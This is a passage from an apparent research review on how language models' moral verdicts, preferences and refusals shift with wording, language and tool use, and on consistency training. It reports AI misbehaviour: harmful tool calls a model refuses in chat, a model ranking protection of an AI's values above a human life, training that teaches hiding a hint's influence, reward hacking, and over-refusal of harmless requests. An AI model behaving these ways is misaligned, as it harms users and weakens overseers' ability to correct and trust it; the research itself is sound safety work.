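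They also gave the models each dilemma with no instructions. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. But the task had changed as well, since someone who describes a quarrel without asking for a ruling may want advice. The replies were also hard to classify, and two human annotators chose the same label for only 66% of them. When Chandak and colleagues dropped their instruction to choose an option, about 99% of responses still recommended one, possibly because the prompt still listed both options.

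Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. In Madur's newer models, switching on light reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, not much more than the variation between identical runs.

### English, Chinese and other languages

In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when given the story in English and supported them when given a Chinese translation. It may have interpreted the story differently in Chinese or reasoned about it differently.

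Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effects of the story's language and the reasoning language by testing nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, on all four combinations of English and Chinese. On 847 Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story's language.

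On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped roughly as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On a second set from a Chinese benchmark, changing the story's language flipped more for several models. Flips caused by the story's language mostly cancelled out, while those caused by reasoning in Chinese tended to go the same way, usually toward leniency.

The models' priorities changed less than the severity of their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted a harsh verdict from each model. The rankings of these considerations had an average correlation of 0.88 across the four combinations. They conclude that the models apply the same priorities with varying strictness, which would be easier to correct than a change in the priorities themselves. But with only six or seven considerations, a correlation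 of 0.88 could still mean that two or three neighbouring pairs swapped places.

The instruction used to produce Chinese reasoning read, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This describes a person as well as a language, so a model could reasonably take it as a request to judge as such a person would. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. Each model also judged each story only once per combination, at a temperature of zero, so there is no measure of random variation to compare the flips with.

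*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models of up to 70 billion parameters in six languages and found larger differences in what models value. In English, Chinese and Russian, words associated with care and fairness made a model more likely to call an action permissible, and words associated with loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less likely. In Hindi, loyalty counted strongly in an action's favour. In Spanish, authority counted strongly in an action's favour, and fairness counted against it.

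This is easier to reconcile with stable priorities because English and Chinese have the same profile here too. Li and colleagues tested only those two languages, so their result may not hold for Hindi or Spanish.

Some of the differences may also come from lapses in competence. When Farid and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of native speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English but 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that often misreads a story will seem to have strange priorities. Farid and colleagues also measured moral language with a word list translated from English, which may work less well in some languages than in others.

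Whether models' political views seem to shift with language depends partly on the questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on the 62 statements of the Political Compass. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the order on the economic or social scale reversed between English and Spanish or French, though some of these pairs were already nearly tied. The size of a shift, and sometimes its direction, also depended on the wording and the questionnaire. The paper cites work by Weeber and colleagues, who used 239 statements from voting-advice tools and found very few differences across five European languages.

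A user's language is evidence about where they live, and some answers should depend on that. For example, whether taxes are too high depends on the current rates where the user lives. There is less reason for a judgment about a family quarrel to change with the language, because translation doesn't change who did what. Someone who thinks moral standards are universal will count nearly every such change in judgment as an error, while someone who thinks they vary between communities will accept some.

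### Do models have an exchange rate for lives?

Judging a quarrel is different from having preferences about the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that models have such preferences and that they fit together. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, showed them in pairs to 23 models and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

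Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a single set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are at least orderly.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

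Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, so this preference may depend on the form of the question. Their method also averages over both orders of the two options, which treats any effect of order as noise.

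Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version to that alternative. Because the content changes, this tests whether answers move in the expected direction, not whether they are invariant.

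Models shown two versions side by side picked the better one about 97% of the time. But across 16 configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences rose without a dip when the models compared each version with a fixed alternative. Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

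The measure is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements has a flat curve and passes. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so part of its lead may come from ignoring the improvements.

### News articles, Reddit posts and vlogs

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences survive a change in the model's task, which neither study above did. It covered over 1.2 million choices by five models. The models were given each pair of options either as a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice.

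One experiment compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about what chance would produce, and paraphrasing had little effect.

Another experiment covered 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events and AI, and fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The broad order held up very well, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Individual outcomes moved much more:

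| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two contexts | Largest utility ratio divided by smallest (median pair of outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47 |

For the last column, Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each context, then compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. The typical shift between two contexts, rather than between the extremes, was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so doubling the utility doesn't mean doubling the lives. Trhlik and colleagues are therefore too literal when they describe the 2.47-fold shift as a change in exchange rates, such as how many lives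 in one region equal one in another. A ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in utility when its denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs shifted more than 100-fold.

A new context can carry relevant information. For example, a vlog script is written in its author's voice, so the model may be predicting what that author would say instead of reporting its own preference. Trhlik and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from such predictions.

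Two of their results are hard to excuse in this way. For traits with a factual answer, 31% of comparisons differed between contexts, compared with 40% for matters of taste, even though a fact such as life expectancy is the same in a vlog as in an essay. These factual shifts, though, mostly reordered rich countries among themselves and poor countries among themselves. More worryingly, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts.

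### Clear cases and close calls

These results are compatible if a framing can shift a model's preference by only a limited amount. Suppose a model favours one answer by some margin, and a new framing shifts it towards the other. Its usual answer changes only if the shift is larger than the margin. In the formula above, with both spreads set to 1, a model that favours x by a margin of 0.2 chooses it 56% of the time. A shift of 0.4 towards the other answer lowers that to 44%, so the model's usual answer changes. With a margin of 3, the same shift only lowers the figure from 98% to 97%.

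In a ranking of 50 outcomes, many pairs are far apart, such as saving a life and going into debt, while many neighbours are nearly tied. Modest shifts in preference therefore change the rank of most outcomes but leave the overall order almost intact. Similarly, if reasoning in Chinese makes every verdict slightly more lenient, only the borderline verdicts flip and the priorities look the same.

The relevant margin is how close a decision is for the model itself. A case that doctors disagree about may be easy for GPT-5.2, and Chandak and colleagues found no relation between how much doctors disagreed about a case and how much a model's answers to it varied. On the Reddit dilemmas, by contrast, variation in a model's answers across identical runs helped predict which verdicts would flip.

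Mazeika and colleagues could also be right that a model's preferences are orderly but wrong that it has a single set of them. A model could rank outcomes without cycles when writing a news article and rank them differently, still without cycles, when writing a vlog. Checking for cycles within one context would not reveal the difference.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The steadiest results come from fairly recent models and the least steady mostly from older or smaller ones, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fading, because the recent models were mostly tested on paraphrases, the mildest change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave matching verdicts on at least nine of Madur's ten reworded pairs, but it was the most sensitive to a change of context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested.

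## What changes inside a model when the representation changes?

A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools may have failed to detect the harm the second time, or it may have detected the harm without refusing. Both can produce the same behavior, so researchers try to tell them apart by studying the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. This usually requires publicly available weights, so the internal measurements below come from open models, not from the strongest systems of late 2026.

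### Activations, directions and patching

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them, and each layer updates the list. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations that track some property of the text.

Researchers find a direction for harmfulness by averaging a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Suppose each request produced only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A new request with activations (3, 2) gets a reading of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The harmful average gets a reading of 1.6 and the harmless average gets −3.4. The new request looks more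 like the harmful ones because 0.2 is closer to 1.6.

A reading shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and patching copies a value from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) illustrates patching with a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then gives "clean", for which the correct answer is "dirty". A scrambled prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second makes "dirty" more likely, that component helps represent the idea of opposites.

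### One circuit problem in fifteen forms

*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a model with 64 layers, on 100 problems about logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates. Each problem asks how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. The researchers wrote every problem in 15 forms, including plain English, Boolean formulas and a matrix. The model's accuracy ranged from 100% with the formulas to 12.5% with a step-by-step trace of the signals.

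Yang and colleagues then averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in each prompt. At the last layer, the prompts fell into 15 tight clusters, one for each form, with a silhouette score of 0.93 (a score of 1 means the clusters are perfectly separate). Form accounted for 96.8% of the variation in the averages, and differences between circuits accounted for the rest. The researchers conclude that the model never merges the forms into a shared representation, and that how a problem is written limits what the model can do with its knowledge.

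Separate clusters don't establish that. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, the first 0 for English and 20 for formulas, and the second 0 or 1 depending on the answer. With equally many examples of each combination, the form would account for 99.8% of the variation and the clusters would be far apart, yet the second number would give the answer by the same rule in both forms. In the measured activations, shared content could likewise be in the remaining 3.2% of the variation. The circuits are also all of one kind, so their content differs little.

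The clusters were just as clear at layer 0, where the silhouette score was 0.94. No layer has processed the prompt at that point, so those clusters can only reflect which tokens each form uses. Averaging over the whole prompt preserves that difference at every later layer. The model also solved at least 90% of the problems in five of the forms, each of which had its own cluster, so a separate cluster can't be what makes a form hard.

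Some of the forms aren't isomorphs either. In the printed example, the signal trace gives the values entering each gate but not which gates they come from, so nobody could work out the effect of flipping an input. The compact notation uses "N" for both NAND and NOR gates. A better test would be to fit a rule that predicts the answer from the model's activations on one form, then try it on another.

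Opiełka and colleagues found both kinds of organisation inside a single model. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They used patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, and a separate analysis to find heads whose output was similar for prompts involving the same relation, such as opposites, whether the prompts were in English, in French or multiple choice. The top 20 heads from each method had at most four in common.

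The attention heads that most affected the answer encoded both the relation and the prompt's format. In one example, Opiełka and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B toward the opposite of "salty" when it was about to translate the word into French. Activations from these heads on English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but those from French prompts favoured French words, and those from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket. Activations from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever prompt format they came from.

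So a model can hold format-independent content while relying mainly on other components to produce its answers. The format-independent heads usually had weaker effects, did little unless the prompt already contained the relation, and may be only a backup. Relations between single words are also far simpler than circuits, so the result shows only that the same could be true of Yang and colleagues' model.

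### Do renamed and rewritten problems fail in the same way?

Hao and colleagues asked a similar question about their Putnam problems, but they compared written solutions, not activations. For each of 18 models and four kinds of renaming, they took the problems the model had solved in their original form. They then measured how many words the model's solution to the renamed problem shared with its original solution, after translating the names. Incorrect solutions shared fewer words with the originals than correct ones did, by 0.75 standard deviations on average. When they compared the solutions with an expert's instead, the difference was only 0.23 standard deviations.

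On the rewritten problems, which keep the method but change the question and the answer, failed solutions also shared fewer words with the expert's, by 0.35 standard deviations. Hao and colleagues call the renaming failures "self-inconsistency" and the rewriting failures "strategy drift". They add that these terms describe a pattern in the text, not the model's internal state.

The pattern is weak evidence even that there are two kinds of failure. A wrong solution usually differs from a right one whatever caused the mistake, so a failed second attempt at the unchanged problem might show the same "self-inconsistency". The overlap scores with the expert's solution, the measure that both kinds of problem share, are also fairly close, at 0.23 and 0.35.

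The expert openings corrected many failures on renamed problems but had no statistically significant effect on rewritten ones. The two kinds of failure may have different causes, or many of the rewritten problems may just be harder. It is still unknown whether both kinds arise from the same internal process. Hao and colleagues suggest examining the activations of open models to find out.

### Recognising harm and refusing

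In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Many researchers then used activation along that direction to measure how harmful the model judges a request to be. But in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

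At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model went on to grant had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the marker that closes the user's turn, their activations instead resembled those of harmless requests that the model grants. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

Steering gave causal evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. The researchers told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

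The unchanged "No" is hard to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a user who wants to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which in that case means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction may therefore just make refusal words more likely, and Zhao and colleagues accepted this possibility in an online discussion of the work. The evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment doesn't depend on how the refusal direction works. Adding the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse harmless requests, so what it encodes can influence behaviour.

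### The refusal signal when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues measured a refusal signal in the five open models that had often refused requests in chat but not when making tool calls. They used harmful and harmless chat requests to find a direction in each model's activations, then measured the signal along that direction just before the model responded. The signal was weaker with tools present in four of the models, but showed no clear drop in Llama 3.1 70B.

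A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers used patching to restore the signal to its level in the matching chat request. The percentages in the second, third and fourth columns are shares of the original unsafe calls.

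| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

Gemma's 90% is a real improvement, because making no call is a safe response, but it rests on only about 40 unsafe calls. Nearly all the calls that remained were unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model uses a tool more than what it does with the tool. Strengthening the signal further also stopped harmless calls. In Gemma, the strongest setting that still gave coherent text cut unsafe calls from 12% of harmful requests to 4%, but removed 82% of harmless tool calls. A mild setting worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without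 reducing harmless ones.

The patching result shows that a weak signal causes some of the unsafe calls. It doesn't rule out a role for refusal in the rest, because the researchers restored only one number at one layer, and a model may spread refusal across several directions and layers. The direction's effect on refusal is also inconsistent, since removing it from Qwen and Gemma made them refuse *more* chat requests. The drop in the signal, like the gap in behaviour, may come partly from the wording of the tool prompts.

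### The same request through two channels

Rodríguez and colleagues presented requests with the same text in chat and with tools, and found that information about harm survived the change in all eight of their models. A direction learned from chat scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time when each was presented with tools. A direction learned with tools worked about as well on chat.

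The models didn't encode harm identically in the two settings, though. The harm directions from chat and from tool use had a cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions computed from two halves of the data from a single setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. The neurons that contributed most to the harm signal also differed. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, disabling the top contributing neurons from one setting reduced that setting's harm signal more than disabling the top contributing neurons from the other. A similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

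The largest difference was in how refusals depended on the readings. In chat, the models refused most harmful requests even when the reading was low. With tools, they mostly began refusing only when the reading passed a certain level. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat, depending on the model. The gap was smaller among requests with the highest readings. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how the perception of harm leads to refusal, not the perception itself.

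That is plausible, but equal readings may not mean equal perceived harm. Tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions, so a general shift may have moved the readings for every request. Part of the higher threshold could then be a measurement offset. The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' weaker signal. Their "refusal" direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, which is how Rodríguez and colleagues define a *harm* direction, so some of the signal's drop may also be a general effect of changing the prompt.

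### Refusing in other languages and for other reasons

Refusal seems to survive translation well in many languages, even though translation changes nearly every token of a request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a direction taken from English requests affects refusals in other languages, and whether directions from three other languages also transfer. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, describes this transfer as nearly perfect among safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which the model's safety training works.

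Ivanova repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have much less training text. Directions from fully or partially aligned languages transferred broadly. Those from strongly misaligned languages didn't reliably affect refusals in any language, including other misaligned ones. The model may understand those languages too poorly to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would be a failure of competence, or it may recognise the harm without connecting it to refusal. The transfer test doesn't show which explanation is right. Ivanova also found that geometrically similar directions could have different effects, so cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

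Refusals given for different reasons overlap only partly inside a model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared requests for information that doesn't exist with similar requests for information a model shouldn't give. Across six small models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give about 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism begins the refusal and later layers add the reason. A model's refusal mechanisms for chat and tool use could also overlap only partly.

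### A shared judgment or separate habits?

These results may mean that a model makes a single judgment of harm, but that this judgment doesn't affect its behaviour in some representations. Alternatively, the model may learn a separate habit for each representation, such as refusing in chat, and these habits may share little inside the model.

Harm directions transfer between chat and tools, and refusal directions transfer between languages, which is hard to reconcile with a model having completely separate habits for each setting or language. But a direction that transfers could be tracking the harmful words, which are in the prompt in both cases, rather than any judgment by the model. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are stronger evidence, because changing the harm signal changed what the models said and did, although they tested this only in chat.

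For tool use, the most plausible account is a mixture. Models carry much of the same information about harm with and without tools, but they learn at least part of the step from that information to a refusal separately in each setting. A single shared judgment doesn't fit all the evidence, because different neurons contribute to the harm signal in the two settings, and restoring one signal left most unsafe calls in place in four of five models. Claude Mythos 5's tendency to call an attack harmful and carry it out anyway fits the mixed account, though nobody has published measurements of its activations during those runs.

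Rodríguez and colleagues can't say which stage of training creates the difference, but training could still help show whether the model relies on a shared judgment or separate habits. If the judgment is shared, teaching a model to refuse harmful tool calls in finance should also make it refuse them in healthcare, because the new examples would connect tool use to a judgment the model already makes. Otherwise, developers would have to train each form and subject separately. *HARC* (2026) reports that training a model to tie its harmfulness and refusal directions together improves safety, which slightly favours the shared judgment.

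## Can models be trained to ignore irrelevant changes, and does that make them safer?

A model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but grant the same request as part of a film script. In consistency training, developers take the model's own response to the plain request and train the model to give it to the disguised one too, so they don't have to write a correct response to every disguised request. If this works well, they may not need to teach a refusal separately for every form and subject.

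### Training on pairs of prompts

Each training example needs a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which is the clean one with something added that shouldn't change the answer. For instance, the clean prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is, with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, and the wrapped prompt might add that the user likes answer A. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as the average of

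d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is the problem, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, f is the part of the model's behaviour that ought to match, and d measures how far apart the two results are. Training adjusts the model to make this number smaller. At zero, the model is invariant under the changes in the training set, though not necessarily under any others.

The simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training, matches what the model writes. The developer runs the model on the clean prompt, saves its answer y, and then trains the model to produce y after the wrapped prompt. The loss is

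−Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the saved answer. Suppose the saved answer is just "B". If the model gives "B" a probability of 20% after the wrapped prompt, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, the loss is about 0.11. Nobody has to know that B is correct, which makes the method cheap, but it also means that a wrong answer to the clean prompt becomes a wrong target.

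Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second version that matches activations instead. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped prompt) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(clean prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h⁰ for those of the original model. It compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The idea came from a patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which avoided giving the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. When the researchers copied in the activations from the clean prompt at every layer, this rose to 86%. Activation training tries to make that effect permanent.

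### What the training did to Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tried both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. One set of tests measured sycophancy, and another used jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal training.

| | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
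| Accuracy with no suggestion from the user | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The output version stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks. It reduced sycophancy much less, partly because Gemini was already fairly resistant. The activation version's gain of 0.7 points on sycophancy is within the margin of error. Models that were less resistant at the start improved more. Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong answer 68% of the time before training and about 80% after training with either version.

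After this training, Gemini also refused many more harmless requests. The two tests exaggerate what ordinary users would notice, because all their requests resemble harmful ones. They are also small, with 86 and 105 requests, but a fall of 25 points on WildJailbreak is far too large to be chance. This probably happened because Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that Gemini had refused in plain form. Every target was therefore a refusal, and a model can lower its loss on such data by refusing more of everything. They expect that mixing in harmless requests would fix this, but they didn't test it.

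Using the model's own answers had a clear advantage in the sycophancy experiment. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, answers from the more recent Gemini 2.0 Flash worked about as well as the model's own.

Even a model's own saved answers become less representative of it as training changes the model. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore have the model write a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each token of that answer:

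δₜ = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p⁰(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

Suppose the user has hinted at C. If the model in training gives "C" a probability of 80% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, δ is ln 8, or about 2.1, and training makes "C" less likely.

Across three open models, the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the new method and to 11.2% with training on saved answers. Training on saved answers to reduce sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by about seven at most. The new method was also very robust to an attacker model trained to defeat it. It is unclear how much more robust it is than the older method, because the paper reports the attacker's success rate against the older method as 5%, 13% and 87% in different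 places.

### The case for training relations directly

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should apply this approach much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that aren't visible in a single answer. For example, a reply that agrees with the user may look sensible until someone compares it with the reply to a user with the opposite opinion. It is also often easier to judge whether two answers are consistent than to write the right answer to either question.

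They define a function φ that is 0 when a set of answers stands in the required relation and −1 when it doesn't. Training then maximises

L + λ × (average φ),

where L is the ordinary training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. The relation doesn't have to be equality. If a model accepts a statement, it should reject whatever contradicts it, and if it says it can solve 70% of some set of maths problems, it should solve about 70%.

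A model that always says "no" is perfectly consistent, so λ must not be too large. If L is simply accuracy and "no" is the correct answer to half the questions, this model scores 0.5. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and gives matching answers to 75% of reworded pairs scores 0.8 − 0.25λ, which is lower than 0.5 when λ is greater than 1.2. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that consistency should not be the only objective. They don't ask for perfect consistency, and they leave open how often training for consistency would make models too rigid.

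*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of uneven treatment in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but refused to write "a blanket attack" on Islam. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with one reward for balanced framing and another for helpfulness. Either reward alone leaves the model a shortcut, because it can hedge on everything to appear balanced or argue enthusiastically for whatever the user wants to appear helpful. With both rewards, the score for balance across paired topics rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

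However, the balance reward scores each answer by how close it comes to the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, rather than by comparing the model's answers to the two paired topics. The midpoint isn't always the most accurate position. Using pairs such as Obama and Reagan also means assuming that the two sides deserve similar treatment, which a critic could dispute for some pairs.

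### Learning to ignore too much

A user's suggestion is sometimes relevant, because someone who says "I think it's B" may well be right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether models can still benefit from good suggestions after consistency training. They applied four consistency methods to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,213 questions.

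On questions the models got wrong without help, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The reduction for correct hints ranged from two points smaller to seven points larger, depending on the model and method. This isn't surprising, because ignoring every hint is the easiest way to minimise the training loss. The hint was correct in 239 of the training questions, and in 144 of those it disagreed with Gemma's own answer, which the output version used as its target. Training on targets that took the hint's correctness into account mostly weakened the whole effect.

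The effect of training also depended heavily on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Placing hints in several positions during training helped with hints at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. The attention heads that carried hints to the answer before training still carried most of the remaining errors afterward. The models seem to have learned habits tied to particular forms of hint more than a general lesson about hints. Both models are small, though, and they answered with a single letter, so a large model that reasons first might learn something more general.

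Training a model on one problem sometimes changes how it handles another, but not always helpfully. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Training on jailbreaks more than halved the model's sycophancy but left jailbreaks about as successful as before training, at 51%.

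A more worrying side effect is concealment. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, report that consistency training can teach a model not to mention a hint that still influences it. In the output version, the model learns to imitate an answer to the clean prompt. That answer never mentions the hint, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one, so the model learns not to mention it either. Their alternative rewards the model only for giving the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it, and doesn't constrain its reasoning.

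### When the clean answer is already bad

Irpan and colleagues warn that without a filter for safe answers, this training could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this risk on 108 "model organisms", open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had trained to misbehave.

Each model had one of four faults. Reward hacking means gaming a measure of success, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the remaining models relied on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

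Africa and Mani then applied seven methods, two of which were the output and activation versions. In the other five, the model produced its own training answers, for example by choosing the most confident of three attempts, revising a draft, or keeping only answers that agreed across formats. The last two columns below show the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

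| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer (all methods) | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

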